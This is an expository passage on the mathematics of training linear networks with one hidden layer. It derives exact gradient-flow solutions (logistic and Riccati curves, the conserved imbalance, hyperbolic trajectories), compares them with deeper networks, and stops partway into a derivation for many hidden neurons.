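# Exact solutions of gradient dynamics in linear networks with one hidden layer, and how deeper networks differ

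## Linear networks, gradient flow and what counts as an exact solution

A neural network passes its input through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of adjustable weights and then, in most networks, applies a fixed nonlinear function called the activation. A linear network has no activations, so it only multiplies its input by a product of matrices. Because that product is itself a single matrix, the network can compute only linear functions, the kind that linear regression fits.

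Training such a network is nevertheless a nonlinear process. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, found long plateaus followed by rapid drops in error, much as in nonlinear networks, and dynamics that change with each added layer. For a network with one hidden layer (one layer of neurons between input and output), theorists have formulas for the entire course of training under several sets of assumptions. They mostly lack such formulas for networks with more hidden layers, which also behave in some qualitatively different ways.

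### The model and its depth

Let the input $x$ have $d$ components, the output $p$ components and the hidden layer $h$ neurons. The network with one hidden layer is

$$f(x) = W_2 W_1 x,$$

where $W_1$ is an $h \times d$ matrix and $W_2$ a $p \times h$ matrix. A deeper linear network multiplies more of them, $f(x) = W_N \cdots W_1 x$. With enough hidden neurons these models cover every linear map from input to output. With fewer than both $d$ and $p$, as Fukumizu (1998), in *Effect of Batch Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks*, points out, $W_2W_1$ has rank at most $h$, and the model is no longer equivalent to linear regression.

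Training uses $n$ examples, each an input $x_k$ with a desired output $y_k$, and lowers the squared loss

$$L(W_1, W_2) = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \lVert y_k - W_2 W_1 x_k \rVert^2 .$$

At each step, gradient descent subtracts from every weight the step size $\eta$ times the derivative of the loss $L$ with respect to that weight. Gradient flow is the limit as $\eta$ goes to zero, with time $t$ equal to $\eta$ times the number of steps. In this limit, the weights $W$ follow the differential equation $dW/dt = -\nabla L$. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Wendin and Altafini, 2025) surveys this equation.

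Linear regression with a single weight $w$ and target $s$ shows how close gradient descent is to gradient flow. The loss is $\frac12(s-w)^2$, gradient flow is $dw/dt = s - w$, and the solution is $w(t) = s + (w_0 - s)e^{-t}$. After ten steps with learning rate $\eta = 0.1$, gradient descent leaves 34.9% of the initial error, while gradient flow leaves 36.8% at the corresponding time $t = 1$. There is no such simple comparison for linear networks with one hidden layer, but *Learning in neural networks and an integrable system* (Fukumizu, 1999) reports that the continuous and discrete versions behave very similarly, though not identically, in simulations.

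Papers on linear networks count layers differently. Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026), in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, like most authors, call $W_2W_1x$ a two-layer network because it has two weight matrices. Saxe and colleagues, like Fukumizu, call the same model three-layer because they count the input, hidden and output neurons. Ziyin, Li and Meng (2022), in *Exact Solutions of a Deep Linear Network*, define depth unambiguously as the number of hidden layers, although they too write "two-layer" for their depth-one case. From here on, $D$ is depth in this sense and $N = D + 1$ is the number of factors.

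| Model | Depth $D$ | Factors $N$ | "Layers", counting weight matrices | "Layers", counting rows of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0 | 1 | one | two |
| One hidden layer | 1 | 2 | two | three |
| Two hidden layers | 2 | 3 | three | four |

### Where the nonlinearity comes from

For a network with one input, one hidden neuron and one output, the loss with target $s$ is $\frac12(s - w_2w_1)^2$. When $s = 1$, the weights $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$ both give zero loss, but their midpoint $(0, 0)$ has loss $\frac12$. A convex function cannot be higher at the midpoint than at both endpoints, so the loss is not jointly convex in the two weights. It is convex in each weight when the other is fixed, and Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, prove the same for the two matrices of a full-sized network.

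Gradient flow here reads

$$\frac{dw_1}{dt} = w_2\,(s - w_2w_1), \qquad \frac{dw_2}{dt} = w_1\,(s - w_2w_1).$$

Each weight changes at a rate proportional to the other. If both are zero, neither moves, however large the error, so the origin is a stationary point. The product $w_2w_1$, which determines the network's function, changes at the rate $(w_1^2 + w_2^2)(s - w_2w_1)$. Starting weights of $(0.1, 0.1)$ and $(1, 0.01)$ give the same function, with $w_2w_1 = 0.01$, but the second network initially learns fifty times as fast. The current function therefore does not determine how the function will change, as it does in linear regression.

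The matrix equations have the same shape. Write $\Sigma_{xx}$ for the average of $x_kx_k^\top$ over the examples (the input correlation matrix) and $\Sigma_{yx}$ for the average of $y_kx_k^\top$ (the input-output correlation matrix). Then

$$\frac{dW_1}{dt} = W_2^\top(\Sigma_{yx} - W_2W_1\Sigma_{xx}), \qquad \frac{dW_2}{dt} = (\Sigma_{yx} - W_2W_1\Sigma_{xx})W_1^\top .$$

The loss is a polynomial of degree four in the weights, so the right-hand sides of the gradient flow equations have degree three. With $N$ weight matrices, the loss has degree $2N$ and the right-hand sides have degree $2N-1$.

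The origin is a stationary point in networks with one or more hidden layers, but the shape of the loss around it depends on depth. In the two-weight example with positive $s$, the loss curves downward at the origin along the diagonal $w_1 = w_2$, with curvature $-s$. With three weights the loss is $\frac12(s - w_3w_2w_1)^2$, and every second derivative at the origin is zero. Some nearby points still have lower loss, but the decrease is third order in the weights, so the gradient near the origin is much smaller.

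### Modes and whitened inputs

The equations depend on the examples only through $\Sigma_{xx}$ and $\Sigma_{yx}$. Most exact results eliminate $\Sigma_{xx}$ by assuming whitened inputs, meaning $\Sigma_{xx} = I$, the identity matrix. A linear change of input coordinates can whiten the data if no input direction is missing, which requires at least as many examples as input components. However, gradient flow on whitened inputs follows a different path from gradient flow on the raw inputs.

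With whitened inputs, $\Sigma_{yx}$ is also the best-fitting linear map, and the loss becomes $\frac12\lVert W_2W_1 - \Sigma_{yx}\rVert_F^2$ plus a constant, where the norm sums the squares of all entries. Training is then a search for two matrices whose product is $\Sigma_{yx}$. The singular value decomposition breaks that target into separate pieces:

$$\Sigma_{yx} = \sum_\alpha s_\alpha u_\alpha v_\alpha^\top .$$

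Each piece, called a mode, multiplies the component of the input along the unit vector $v_\alpha$ by the strength $s_\alpha \geq 0$ and outputs the result along the unit vector $u_\alpha$. The $v_\alpha$ are perpendicular to each other, and so are the $u_\alpha$.

Suppose that the training set has four examples. The input $(1,1)$ has the desired output $(3,-3)$, the input $(1,-1)$ has the desired output $(1,1)$, and the other two examples are these with all signs reversed. The average of $xx^\top$ is the identity, so the inputs are already white, and

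$$\Sigma_{yx} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ -1 & -2 \end{pmatrix} = 3\,u_1v_1^\top + 1\,u_2v_2^\top,$$

with $v_1 = u_2 = (1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $v_2 = u_1 = (1,-1)/\sqrt2$. The strong mode, of strength 3, turns the sum of the two inputs into a difference between the outputs. The weak mode, of strength 1, turns the difference between the inputs into a sum. None of the four matrix entries shows this structure by itself.

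Saxe and colleagues show that the modes separate even without full whitening if the principal axes of the inputs coincide with the vectors $v_\alpha$, whatever the variances along those axes. They found that MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, approximately meets this condition.

### The landscape and the early history

Baldi and Hornik characterized the stationary points of the loss, where training can stop, for networks with one hidden layer. They assumed that $\Sigma_{xx}$ is invertible and that $\Sigma_{yx}\Sigma_{xx}^{-1}\Sigma_{yx}^\top$ has full rank and distinct eigenvalues. The loss then has a single minimum, up to weight changes that leave the network's function unchanged, and every other stationary point is a saddle, from which the loss decreases in some direction. With whitened inputs, the network at the minimum keeps the $h$ strongest modes and drops the rest.

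In the four-example data, training a network with one hidden neuron can stop at three functions. The zero function has loss 5, the weak mode alone has loss 4.5, and the strong mode alone has loss 0.5. Only the last is a minimum, and the other two are saddles. With a second hidden neuron, the strong mode alone also becomes a saddle, and the minimum has both modes and loss zero. The weights are never unique, because $(W_2C)(C^{-1}W_1) = W_2W_1$ for any invertible matrix $C$.

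Baldi and Hornik asserted without proof that the main features carry over to several hidden layers. Kawaguchi (2016) proved this in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, showing that at any depth, every local minimum of the squared loss is global and every other stationary point is a saddle. But the deeper networks have "bad" saddles, where no direction has negative curvature, like the origin of the three-weight example. Kawaguchi places them in networks with more than three layers, counting rows of neurons, which means two or more hidden layers, so the landscape changes between one hidden layer and two even before we consider the dynamics.

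The study of the landscape began in 1989, and exact results on the path of training came about a decade later. Fukumizu derived them in 1998 while studying overtraining, in which error on new data rises after some point although error on the training data keeps falling. In simulations of batch learning, where every step uses all the examples, overtraining was strong when the network had more hidden neurons than the target function needed. To explain this, he solved an approximate form of the gradient flow, written as a matrix equation, for starting weights that satisfy a balance condition. In 2013 Saxe and colleagues solved the equations for a different, partly overlapping set of starting weights. Their solution follows each mode separately and shows how the mode's strength determines how fast it is learned. The method extends to any depth.

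### Several meanings of "exact solution"

"Exact solution" most often means a solution for the weights, or at least the function $W_2W_1$, at every time $t$. Saxe and colleagues use the phrase this way.

Ziyin and colleagues use "exact solution" to describe where the loss is lowest, rather than how the weights change during training. They add weight decay (a penalty on the squares of the weights) and random noise on the hidden neurons, restrict the network to one output, and derive the form of every global minimum at any depth. The form is complete except for one number $b$, which solves a polynomial equation whose roots have no general formula. They call any $b \geq 0$ that satisfies this equation a "solution", whether or not it gives the global minimum. At the trivial solution, $b = 0$, all weights are zero and the network outputs zero for every input.

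"Exact solution" has another meaning for stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the slope from a small random batch of examples at each step. This randomness can keep the weights moving indefinitely. In that case, an exact solution is a stationary distribution, a formula for how often the weights visit each region in the long run. For a single regression weight with gradient noise of constant variance and a small learning rate, the distribution is a bell curve around the minimum, with variance proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. The stationary distribution does not give how long training takes to approach it.

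Time courses themselves differ in how many starting points they cover. A general solution holds for every initialization, a particular one only for a special class. General solutions are hard to find because the modes share the hidden neurons. Let $a_\alpha$ be the vector of $h$ weights that lead from input direction $v_\alpha$ into the hidden layer, and $b_\alpha$ the vector of $h$ weights that lead from there to output direction $u_\alpha$. For whitened inputs Saxe and colleagues derive

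$$\frac{da_\alpha}{dt} = (s_\alpha - a_\alpha\cdot b_\alpha)\,b_\alpha - \sum_{\gamma\neq\alpha}(a_\alpha\cdot b_\gamma)\,b_\gamma$$

and a matching equation for $b_\alpha$. The first term pushes the learned strength $a_\alpha\cdot b_\alpha$ towards $s_\alpha$. The sum is competition from all the other modes. It disappears if $a_\alpha$ and $b_\alpha$ point along one line in the hidden layer and different modes use perpendicular lines. Weights that start this way stay this way, and every mode then behaves like the network with two weights. The catch is that such a start depends on the data, since it uses the singular vectors of $\Sigma_{yx}$. In simulations, though, the resulting curves came close to those of networks that started from small random weights.

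Fukumizu's balance condition, $W_1W_1^\top = W_2^\top W_2$, does not involve the data. In 1999 Fukumizu argued that it does not restrict the possible initializations, since it only removes some of the freedom in splitting a function into two factors. Yarotsky, Golikov and Gusev (2026), in *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions*, call the same condition quite specific and note that random Gaussian weights do not satisfy it. Both remarks are correct, because the condition restricts the starting weights but not the function they represent. The starting weights still affect the path, as the pairs $(0.1, 0.1)$ and $(1, 0.01)$ showed, so a solution for balanced weights does not cover every choice of starting weights.

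Some "solutions" are also less explicit than others. Take a single mode in which all layers start with equal weights, and let $u$ be the product of those weights. With one hidden layer, $du/dt = 2u(s-u)$, and separating the variables gives the time at which the mode reaches strength $u$:

$$t = \int_{u_0}^{u}\frac{du'}{2u'(s-u')} = \frac{1}{2s}\ln\frac{u\,(s-u_0)}{u_0\,(s-u)} .$$

Rearranging this gives an explicit formula for $u$ at time $t$. With two hidden layers the equation is $du/dt = 3u^{4/3}(s-u)$. It can still be integrated in elementary functions, but the result combines logarithms, an arctangent and the inverse cube root of $u$, and can't be solved for $u$ algebraically. The problem has been reduced to one integral, which gives the time at which the mode reaches a given strength. Finding the strength at a given time requires inverting it numerically. Saxe and colleagues say their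 equation for general depth can be integrated, "though the expression is complicated".

Finally, a formula can be exact for an equation that is an approximation or a limit. Fukumizu assumes that inputs are white in the population they come from, drops the terms due to sampling fluctuations in a large training set, and solves the remaining equation. Saxe and colleagues assume that the training inputs themselves are exactly white, so they don't need this approximation. Two of the 2026 papers let the size of the network go to infinity. Martin and colleagues start from a closed-form solution at finite size, for whitened inputs and a structured initialization, and derive from it the limiting distribution of all the singular values at each time. Yarotsky and colleagues allow ordinary Gaussian starting weights. For a network whose two matrices are transposes of each other and whose target is the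 identity, they obtain the limiting loss curve, averaged over the random start.

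## The rescaling symmetry and the exact solution for a single mode

A mode that does not compete with others trains like the two-weight network of the previous section. Write $a$ for its input weight, $b$ for its output weight and $s$ for its strength. Gradient flow on the loss $L = \frac12(s-ab)^2$ then reads

$$\frac{da}{dt} = b\,(s-ab), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = a\,(s-ab).$$

These equations have an explicit solution for every pair of starting weights. From here on we take $s$ to be positive, since a negative target gives the same curves with the sign of $b$ reversed.

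### The symmetry and its conserved quantity

Multiply $a$ by a positive number $k$ and divide $b$ by $k$. The product $ab$ stays the same, and so do the network's function and the loss. Since $L(ka, b/k)$ does not depend on $k$, its derivative with respect to $k$ is zero. At $k=1$ this means

$$a\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} - b\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = 0 .$$

Under gradient flow the two slopes equal $-da/dt$ and $-db/dt$, so $a\,da/dt = b\,db/dt$, and therefore

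$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(a^2-b^2\right) = 0 .$$

The imbalance $c = a^2 - b^2$ keeps its initial value throughout training and therefore depends on the starting weights, not on the data. The derivation uses only the fact that the loss depends on the weights through their product, so it works for any differentiable loss. *Optimization Insights into Deep Diagonal Linear Networks* (Labarrière, Molinari and colleagues, 2024) proves this for products of two or more weights.

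Saxe and colleagues obtained this conserved quantity from Noether's theorem, which links the symmetries of mechanical systems to conserved quantities such as energy and momentum. Gradient flow is not a mechanical system of that kind, and *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (Nguyen and Montúfar, 2026) shows that the link is weaker there. A continuous symmetry always gives a direction in which the loss is flat, here $(a, -b)$, and gradient flow moves at right angles to it. If this direction is the gradient of some function, that function is conserved. Rescaling meets this condition because $(a,-b)$ is the gradient of $\frac12(a^2-b^2)$, but some symmetries of wider networks do not.

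Gradient descent with a finite step size $\eta$ conserves the imbalance only approximately. Each step multiplies $c$ by $1-\eta^2(s-ab)^2$, so balanced weights stay exactly balanced, while a nonzero imbalance shrinks by 1% in a step when $\eta = 0.1$ and the error is 1.

### The hyperbolas

With $a$ on the horizontal axis and $b$ on the vertical axis, each trajectory lies on a curve $a^2-b^2=c$. For positive $c$ this is a hyperbola that opens to the left and right and crosses the horizontal axis at $\pm\sqrt c$. For negative $c$ it opens upwards and downwards, and for $c=0$ it consists of the two diagonals. The weights with zero loss form another hyperbola, $ab=s$, with one branch in the upper right quadrant and one in the lower left. Trajectories meet this hyperbola at right angles.

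The sign of $a+b$ determines which branch a trajectory reaches. The sum obeys $d(a+b)/dt = (a+b)(s-ab)$, so its sign never changes. If $a+b$ is positive at the start, training ends on the upper right branch, and if it is negative, on the lower left one. If it is zero, the weights shrink towards the saddle at the origin. With $s=1$, a network that starts at $(0.1, -0.1)$ converges to the origin, where the loss is $\frac12$. One that starts at $(0.11, -0.1)$ passes the saddle, and its product $ab$ reaches half the target by $t\approx5.3$.

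The product $u = ab$ and the imbalance together determine both weights, up to a common sign. Because $(a^2+b^2)^2 = (a^2-b^2)^2 + 4a^2b^2$, we have $a^2+b^2 = \sqrt{c^2+4u^2}$. Min, Tarmoun and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Flow on Overparametrized Linear Networks*, use the equivalent formulas

$$a^2 = \frac{\sqrt{c^2+4u^2}+c}{2}, \qquad b^2 = \frac{\sqrt{c^2+4u^2}-c}{2}.$$

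Setting $u=s$ gives the final weights without solving for how fast training goes. For example, when $s=1$, weights that start at $a=b=0.1$ converge to $(1,1)$. Weights that start at $a=1$, $b=0$ have an imbalance of 1, so $a^2$ converges to $(1+\sqrt5)/2$, which gives $a\approx1.272$ and $b\approx0.786$.

### Balanced weights and the logistic curve

Suppose that $a=b>0$. The product then obeys $du/dt = 2u(s-u)$, the equation that the previous section integrated. A short way to the explicit solution is to follow the ratio of what the network has learned to what is still missing, $r = u/(s-u)$. By the chain rule,

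$$\frac{dr}{dt} = \frac{s}{(s-u)^2}\,\frac{du}{dt} = \frac{2su}{s-u} = 2s\,r .$$

So $r$ grows exponentially, $r(t) = r_0e^{2st}$. Solving for $u$ gives the formula of Saxe and colleagues,

$$u(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st}}{e^{2st}-1+s/u_0} .$$

This is the logistic curve, also used to model a population that grows towards a limit. While $u$ is small, it grows exponentially at rate $2s$. It rises fastest at $u=s/2$, and then the remaining error decays exponentially, again at rate $2s$. Wendin and Altafini note that in balanced diagonal networks of any depth, each mode obeys a generalized logistic equation.

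The network has learned half of the mode when $r=1$, at time

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{1}{2s}\ln\frac{s-u_0}{u_0} .$$

For $s=1$ and initial weights $a=b=0.1$, the product reaches half the target at time $\frac12\ln 99\approx2.30$. It reaches 10% at 1.20 and 90% at 3.40. Starting from weights ten times smaller delays the halfway point only to 4.61, because the halfway time depends logarithmically on the initial size.

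The learning time depends more on the strength $s$ of the mode than on its initial value. Going from $u=\varepsilon$ to $u=s-\varepsilon$ takes $\frac1s\ln\frac{s-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, so the learning time is of order $1/s$. The four-example data of the previous section have modes of strength 3 and 1. If both start at $u_0=0.01$, the strong mode reaches 50% of its strength at $t\approx0.95$, when the weak one is at 6%. The strong mode reaches 90% at $t\approx1.32$, when the weak one is still at 12%.

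Linear regression on the same data shows no such order, because it learns half of every mode by $t=\ln2\approx0.69$, whatever the mode's strength. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make this comparison for uncorrelated inputs of unequal variance. In that case, linear regression learns high-variance inputs first, while the network with a hidden layer starts with the inputs that correlate most with the output. The difference arises because feedback between the layers makes both weights grow slowly while both are small.

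How well the curve describes nonlinear networks has to be determined by experiment. Saxe and colleagues compared it with a network that had tanh activations (a smooth function that levels off at $\pm1$), trained on 32 input patterns with a hierarchical structure. The agreement was reasonable, but they thought it probably depended on the task. Nam and colleagues describe an experiment in which a network with one hidden layer and ReLU activations (which set negative values to zero) learned many parity tasks, some much more frequent than others. A model with one logistic curve per task, calibrated on the first task alone, predicted when the network would learn the rest. They offer this as an explanation of emergence, the sudden appearance of abilities in language models.

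### Unbalanced weights and a Riccati equation

With an imbalance $c$, the expression for $a^2+b^2$ turns the two equations into one for the product:

$$\frac{du}{dt} = \sqrt{c^2+4u^2}\,(s-u) .$$

If $u=0$, the product initially grows at the rate $|c|s$. An unbalanced network therefore starts learning immediately, whereas a balanced one stays at the origin. The rank of the network's function can change during training only if the weights are unbalanced. *Learning deep linear neural networks* (2019) gives an example of such a change, with weights 0 and 1 and target 1.

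The square root makes the equation look harder than it is. Take half the sum and half the difference of the weights,

$$p = \frac{a+b}{2}, \qquad q = \frac{a-b}{2}, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad u = p^2-q^2, \quad c = 4pq .$$

Adding and subtracting the original equations gives

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p\,(s-u), \qquad \frac{dq}{dt} = -q\,(s-u) .$$

While the product is too small, $p$ grows and $q$ shrinks in proportion, and $pq$ stays constant. One variable is therefore enough. Let $z = (p/p_0)^2$, where $p_0$ and $q_0$ are the starting values and $p_0\neq0$. Then $q^2 = q_0^2/z$ and $u = p_0^2z - q_0^2/z$. Differentiating $z$ gives $dz/dt = 2z(s-u)$, which becomes

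$$\frac{dz}{dt} = 2sz - 2p_0^2z^2 + 2q_0^2, \qquad z(0)=1 .$$

An equation whose right-hand side is quadratic in the unknown is called a Riccati equation. This one has constant coefficients, and we can solve it in much the same way as the logistic equation. The right-hand side is zero at

$$z_\pm = \frac{2s\pm\omega}{4p_0^2}, \qquad \omega = \sqrt{4s^2+c^2} .$$

The ratio $y = (z-z_+)/(z-z_-)$ then obeys $dy/dt = -\omega y$, so that

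$$z(t) = \frac{z_+ - z_-\,y(t)}{1-y(t)}, \qquad y(t) = \frac{1-z_+}{1-z_-}\,e^{-\omega t} .$$

The weights are then $a = p_0\sqrt z + q_0/\sqrt z$ and $b = p_0\sqrt z - q_0/\sqrt z$. When $q_0=0$, the solution reduces to the logistic curve.

Starting from $a=1$, $b=0$ with $s=1$, we have $p_0=q_0=\frac12$ and $\omega=\sqrt5$, and $z$ rises from 1 to $2+\sqrt5\approx4.236$. The final values are $p\approx1.029$ and $q\approx0.243$, so $a=p+q\approx1.272$ and $b=p-q\approx0.786$, consistent with the hyperbola. The product $ab$ reaches half the target at $t\approx0.60$.

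Saxe and colleagues gave essentially this solution in an appendix in 2013. They described the position on the hyperbola by a single coordinate $\theta$, with $a=\sqrt c\cosh\frac\theta2$ and $b=\sqrt c\sinh\frac\theta2$ for positive $c$, and integrated to find the time it takes to get from one $\theta$ to another. Their printed equation, $d\theta/dt = s - c\sinh\theta$ in units where their time constant is 1, is missing a factor of two, and the right-hand side should be $2s - c\sinh\theta$. Under the printed equation, training would stop at half the target, but their conclusion that learning takes a time of order $1/s$ for small weights still holds.

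The variables $p$ and $q$ come from *Three Mechanisms of Feature Learning in a Linear Network* (Xu and Ziyin, 2024), whose solution also covers many hidden neurons. Their loss lacks the factor $\frac12$, so their rates are twice as large. They interpret the squared learning speed as a sum of two terms, which for one neuron and the loss used here is $\omega^2 = 4s^2+c^2$. The first term depends on the target and the second only on the starting weights. *Get rich quick* (Kunin, Raventós and colleagues, 2024) instead solves a Riccati equation for the ratio of the weights. In the scalar case, the ratio $m=b/a$ obeys $dm/dt = s - cm - sm^2$. When $a=b$, this equation doesn't determine how the weights change, because the ratio is always 1.

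### A clock that makes the equations linear

The choice of $z$ may seem like a lucky guess, but there is a reason why it works. Both of the original equations contain the factor $s-ab$. Define a new time $\tau$ that starts at zero and advances at the rate $d\tau/dt = s-ab$. This clock runs fast while the error is large and almost stops near the end of training. Dividing each equation by the rate gives

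$$\frac{da}{d\tau} = b, \qquad \frac{db}{d\tau} = a .$$

The equations are now linear, and the target has dropped out. Their solution is $p = p_0e^{\tau}$ and $q = q_0e^{-\tau}$, or in the original weights

$$a = a_0\cosh\tau + b_0\sinh\tau, \qquad b = b_0\cosh\tau + a_0\sinh\tau .$$

From $(1,0)$ this is simply $a=\cosh\tau$ and $b=\sinh\tau$. With $s=1$ the clock never gets past $\tau\approx0.722$, where the product of the two equals 1.

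The target determines only how quickly the weights move along the hyperbola and where they stop. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) proves more generally that multiplying the velocity of a gradient flow by a positive factor, even one that varies over time, leaves its path unchanged, although the new flow may cover only the first part of that path. In the two-weight network, the linear equations are the gradient flow of $-ab$, which would carry the weights along the hyperbola forever. Training on the squared loss covers the part up to $ab=s$. If the product starts above the target, the weights move backwards along the hyperbola, and the same formulas hold with negative $\tau$.

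It remains to convert $\tau$ back into $t$. Since the product is $p_0^2e^{2\tau} - q_0^2e^{-2\tau}$, the clock obeys

$$\frac{d\tau}{dt} = s - p_0^2e^{2\tau} + q_0^2e^{-2\tau},$$

and $z$ is just $e^{2\tau}$, which turns this into the Riccati equation. Tarmoun, Franca and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Gradient Flow in Overparameterized Linear models*, attribute the exact solvability of networks with one hidden layer to their conservation laws. For a single mode, conservation of $c$ reduces two equations to one and so gives the time as an integral. Conservation alone does not ensure that we can invert the integral. That works here because the linear equations make the product a combination of $e^{2\tau}$ and $e^{-2\tau}$.

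With three weights, the same time variable $\tau$ gives $da/d\tau = bc$ and two similar equations, where $c$ is now the third weight. These equations are still nonlinear. If all three weights start at the same value $w_0$, each equals $w_0/(1-w_0\tau)$. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (2026) uses power laws of this kind in a model that raises two sets of weights to a common power and subtracts the results, with each set initialized differently. Labarrière and colleagues find that the equation yields no analytical expression when there are more than two layers and they start with different weights.

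The clock is useful even where a solution in $t$ is out of reach. A diagonal linear network gives each input its own pair of weights, $f(x)=\sum_i a_ib_ix_i$. All the pairs contribute to the same error, so their equations do not separate. But each pair has a clock $\xi_i$, the negative of the loss gradient with respect to $\theta_i=a_ib_i$, integrated over time. Labarrière and colleagues, following a method that they credit to Woodworth and colleagues, write

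$$\theta_i = \frac{|c_i|}{2}\sinh\left(2\xi_i + \ln\left|\frac{a_i(0)+b_i(0)}{a_i(0)-b_i(0)}\right|\right).$$

Suppose that there is one training example, with input $(1,2)$ and desired output 1. Any $\theta$ with $\theta_1+2\theta_2=1$ fits it perfectly. Let every pair start at $(\alpha,0)$, so that $\theta_i = \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\sinh2\xi_i$. Throughout training, $\xi_2=2\xi_1$, because the second input is twice as large as the first. This relation and the condition for a perfect fit determine where training ends, so we don't need to solve for the time course. For $\alpha=10$, the hyperbolic sine is nearly linear over the relevant range, and training ends at about $(0.2, 0.4)$, the solution with the smallest sum of squares. For $\alpha=0.01$, it is nearly exponential, and training ends at about $(0.004, 0.498)$, close to the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values, $(0, 0.5)$.

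### From a sigmoid to an exponential

The imbalance also controls the shape of the learning curve. The table gives exact solutions for $s=1$, all starting from the same function, $u=0.01$.

| Imbalance $c$ | Starting $(a,b)$ | Time to 10% | Time to 50% | Time to 90% | Final $(a,b)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.100, 0.100) | 1.20 | 2.30 | 3.40 | (1.000, 1.000) |
| 0.1 | (0.318, 0.031) | 0.65 | 1.72 | 2.82 | (1.025, 0.975) |
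| 1 | (1.000, 0.010) | 0.095 | 0.59 | 1.49 | (1.272, 0.786) |
| 10 | (3.162, 0.003) | 0.010 | 0.068 | 0.23 | (3.178, 0.315) |

Balanced weights spend about a third of the time to 90% on the first tenth of the target. With $c=10$ that share is about 4%, and the initial plateau has disappeared. When $|c|$ is much larger than $2s$, the square root in the equation for $u$ hardly changes during training, and the solution is close to

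$$u(t) \approx s - (s-u_0)\,e^{-|c|t} .$$

This is the linear regression curve, run $|c|$ times as fast. For $c=10$, it gives a halfway point of 0.0683, compared with the exact value of 0.0682.

The learning curve is sigmoidal only if $|c|<s/\sqrt2$. Learning speeds up only while $\sqrt{c^2+4u^2}\,(s-u)$ increases with $u$. The derivative of this expression is zero where $8u^2-4su+c^2=0$, which has two distinct real solutions only when $|c|$ is below that threshold. With a larger imbalance, a network that starts below the target learns fastest at the start and then keeps slowing down. This happens for the start at $(1,0)$ with $s=1$, where $|c|=1$.

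The sum $a^2+b^2$, which multiplies the error in the equation for $u$, is the tangent kernel of this small network. With $c=10$ it rises by 2% during training, from 10.00 to 10.20, so the network is close to the kernel regime. The balanced network is in the feature-learning regime, and its kernel grows a hundredfold, from 0.02 to 2. The kernel changes so little with $c=10$ because the heavy weight, which contributes most of the sum, changes by only half a percent (see the table). Almost all of the change in $u$ comes from the light weight.

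Imbalance also sets a minimum speed at which the loss decreases. The relative rate of decrease is $2\sqrt{c^2+4u^2}$, which is at least $2|c|$, so Min and colleagues conclude that any nonzero imbalance makes the loss converge to zero exponentially. For balanced weights, they use the product to bound the rate, which is at least $4u_0$ if $0<u_0<s$. Starting from $a=b=0.1$, this bound is only 0.04, while the actual rate rises to 4.

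Whether an imbalance is large enough to treat the heavier weight as frozen depends on the strength of the target. In *Improving Adaptivity via Over-Parameterization in Sequence Models*, Li and Lin (2024) compare freezing this weight with training both weights in the statistical problem of recovering many numbers from noisy observations. Each number has its own pair of weights, which starts at $b=0$ and some positive $a$. If $a$ is frozen at 1, the network learns half of any target by $t=0.69$. If $a$ starts at 1 but also trains, the exact solution gives half-times of 0.69 for a target of 0.1, 0.60 for a target of 1 and 0.18 for a target of 10. Training both weights therefore fits large targets sooner but barely speeds up small ones, which may be mostly noise. By stopping this training early, Li and Lin obtain a nearly optimal error rate in cases where the frozen version does much worse. Their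 proof replaces the equation for $u$ with simpler bounds rather than using the explicit solution above.

The equation for $u$ contains only $c^2$, so it makes no difference which of the two weights is heavier. This changes as soon as the neuron has several inputs and its input weights do not start in the direction of the target. Kunin and colleagues treat one hidden neuron with whitened inputs, where $a$ becomes the length of the vector of input weights. Let $\phi$ be the cosine of the angle between this vector and the target vector, whose length is $s$. Then

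$$\frac{du}{dt} = \sqrt{c^2+4u^2}\,(\phi s-u),$$

and $\phi$ has an equation of its own. They solve the pair exactly. If the output weight is much heavier than the input weights, the input weights turn quickly towards the target, and the network's function follows nearly the same path as in linear regression. If the input weights are much heavier, the network quickly learns as much as it can in their initial direction, until $u=\phi s$, and then turns slowly, at a rate of order $s^2/|c|$. For $s=1$ and $c=10$, a neuron that starts at an angle of 60 degrees gets through the first phase within a few tenths of a unit of time, but it takes roughly 16 units to bring $\phi^2$ from 0.25 to 0.9.

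## Many hidden neurons: a solution for any initialization

With several hidden neurons, the network's error depends on all of them, so each neuron's equations involve the others. Xu and Ziyin solve these equations for any number of neurons, any starting weights and a separate learning rate for each layer, provided the network has one output and all training inputs lie on a line.

### One clock for all neurons

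Suppose that example $k$ has the input $r_k n$, where $r_k$ is a number and $n$ is a unit vector shared by all examples. Let $a_i$ be the component along $n$ of the input weights of neuron $i$, and $b_i$ its output weight. A fixed factor $\gamma$ multiplies the output, as is common in the theory of wide networks. The network then turns the input $rn$ into the output $ur$, with

$$u = \gamma\sum_{i=1}^h a_ib_i .$$

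In units where $r_k^2$ averages to 1, the loss is $\frac12(s-u)^2$ plus a constant, where $s$ is the average of $r_ky_k$. The whole training set therefore acts like a single example with input 1 and desired output $s$. With learning rates $\eta_a$ and $\eta_b$ for the two layers, gradient flow reads

$$\frac{da_i}{dt} = \eta_a\gamma\,b_i\,(s-u), \qquad \frac{db_i}{dt} = \eta_b\gamma\,a_i\,(s-u).$$

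The half sum and half difference of the previous section still help, once they take the learning rates into account:

$$p_i = \tfrac12\left(\sqrt{\eta_b}\,a_i+\sqrt{\eta_a}\,b_i\right), \qquad q_i = \tfrac12\left(\sqrt{\eta_b}\,a_i-\sqrt{\eta_a}\,b_i\right).$$

Writing $g = \gamma\sqrt{\eta_a\eta_b}$, we get

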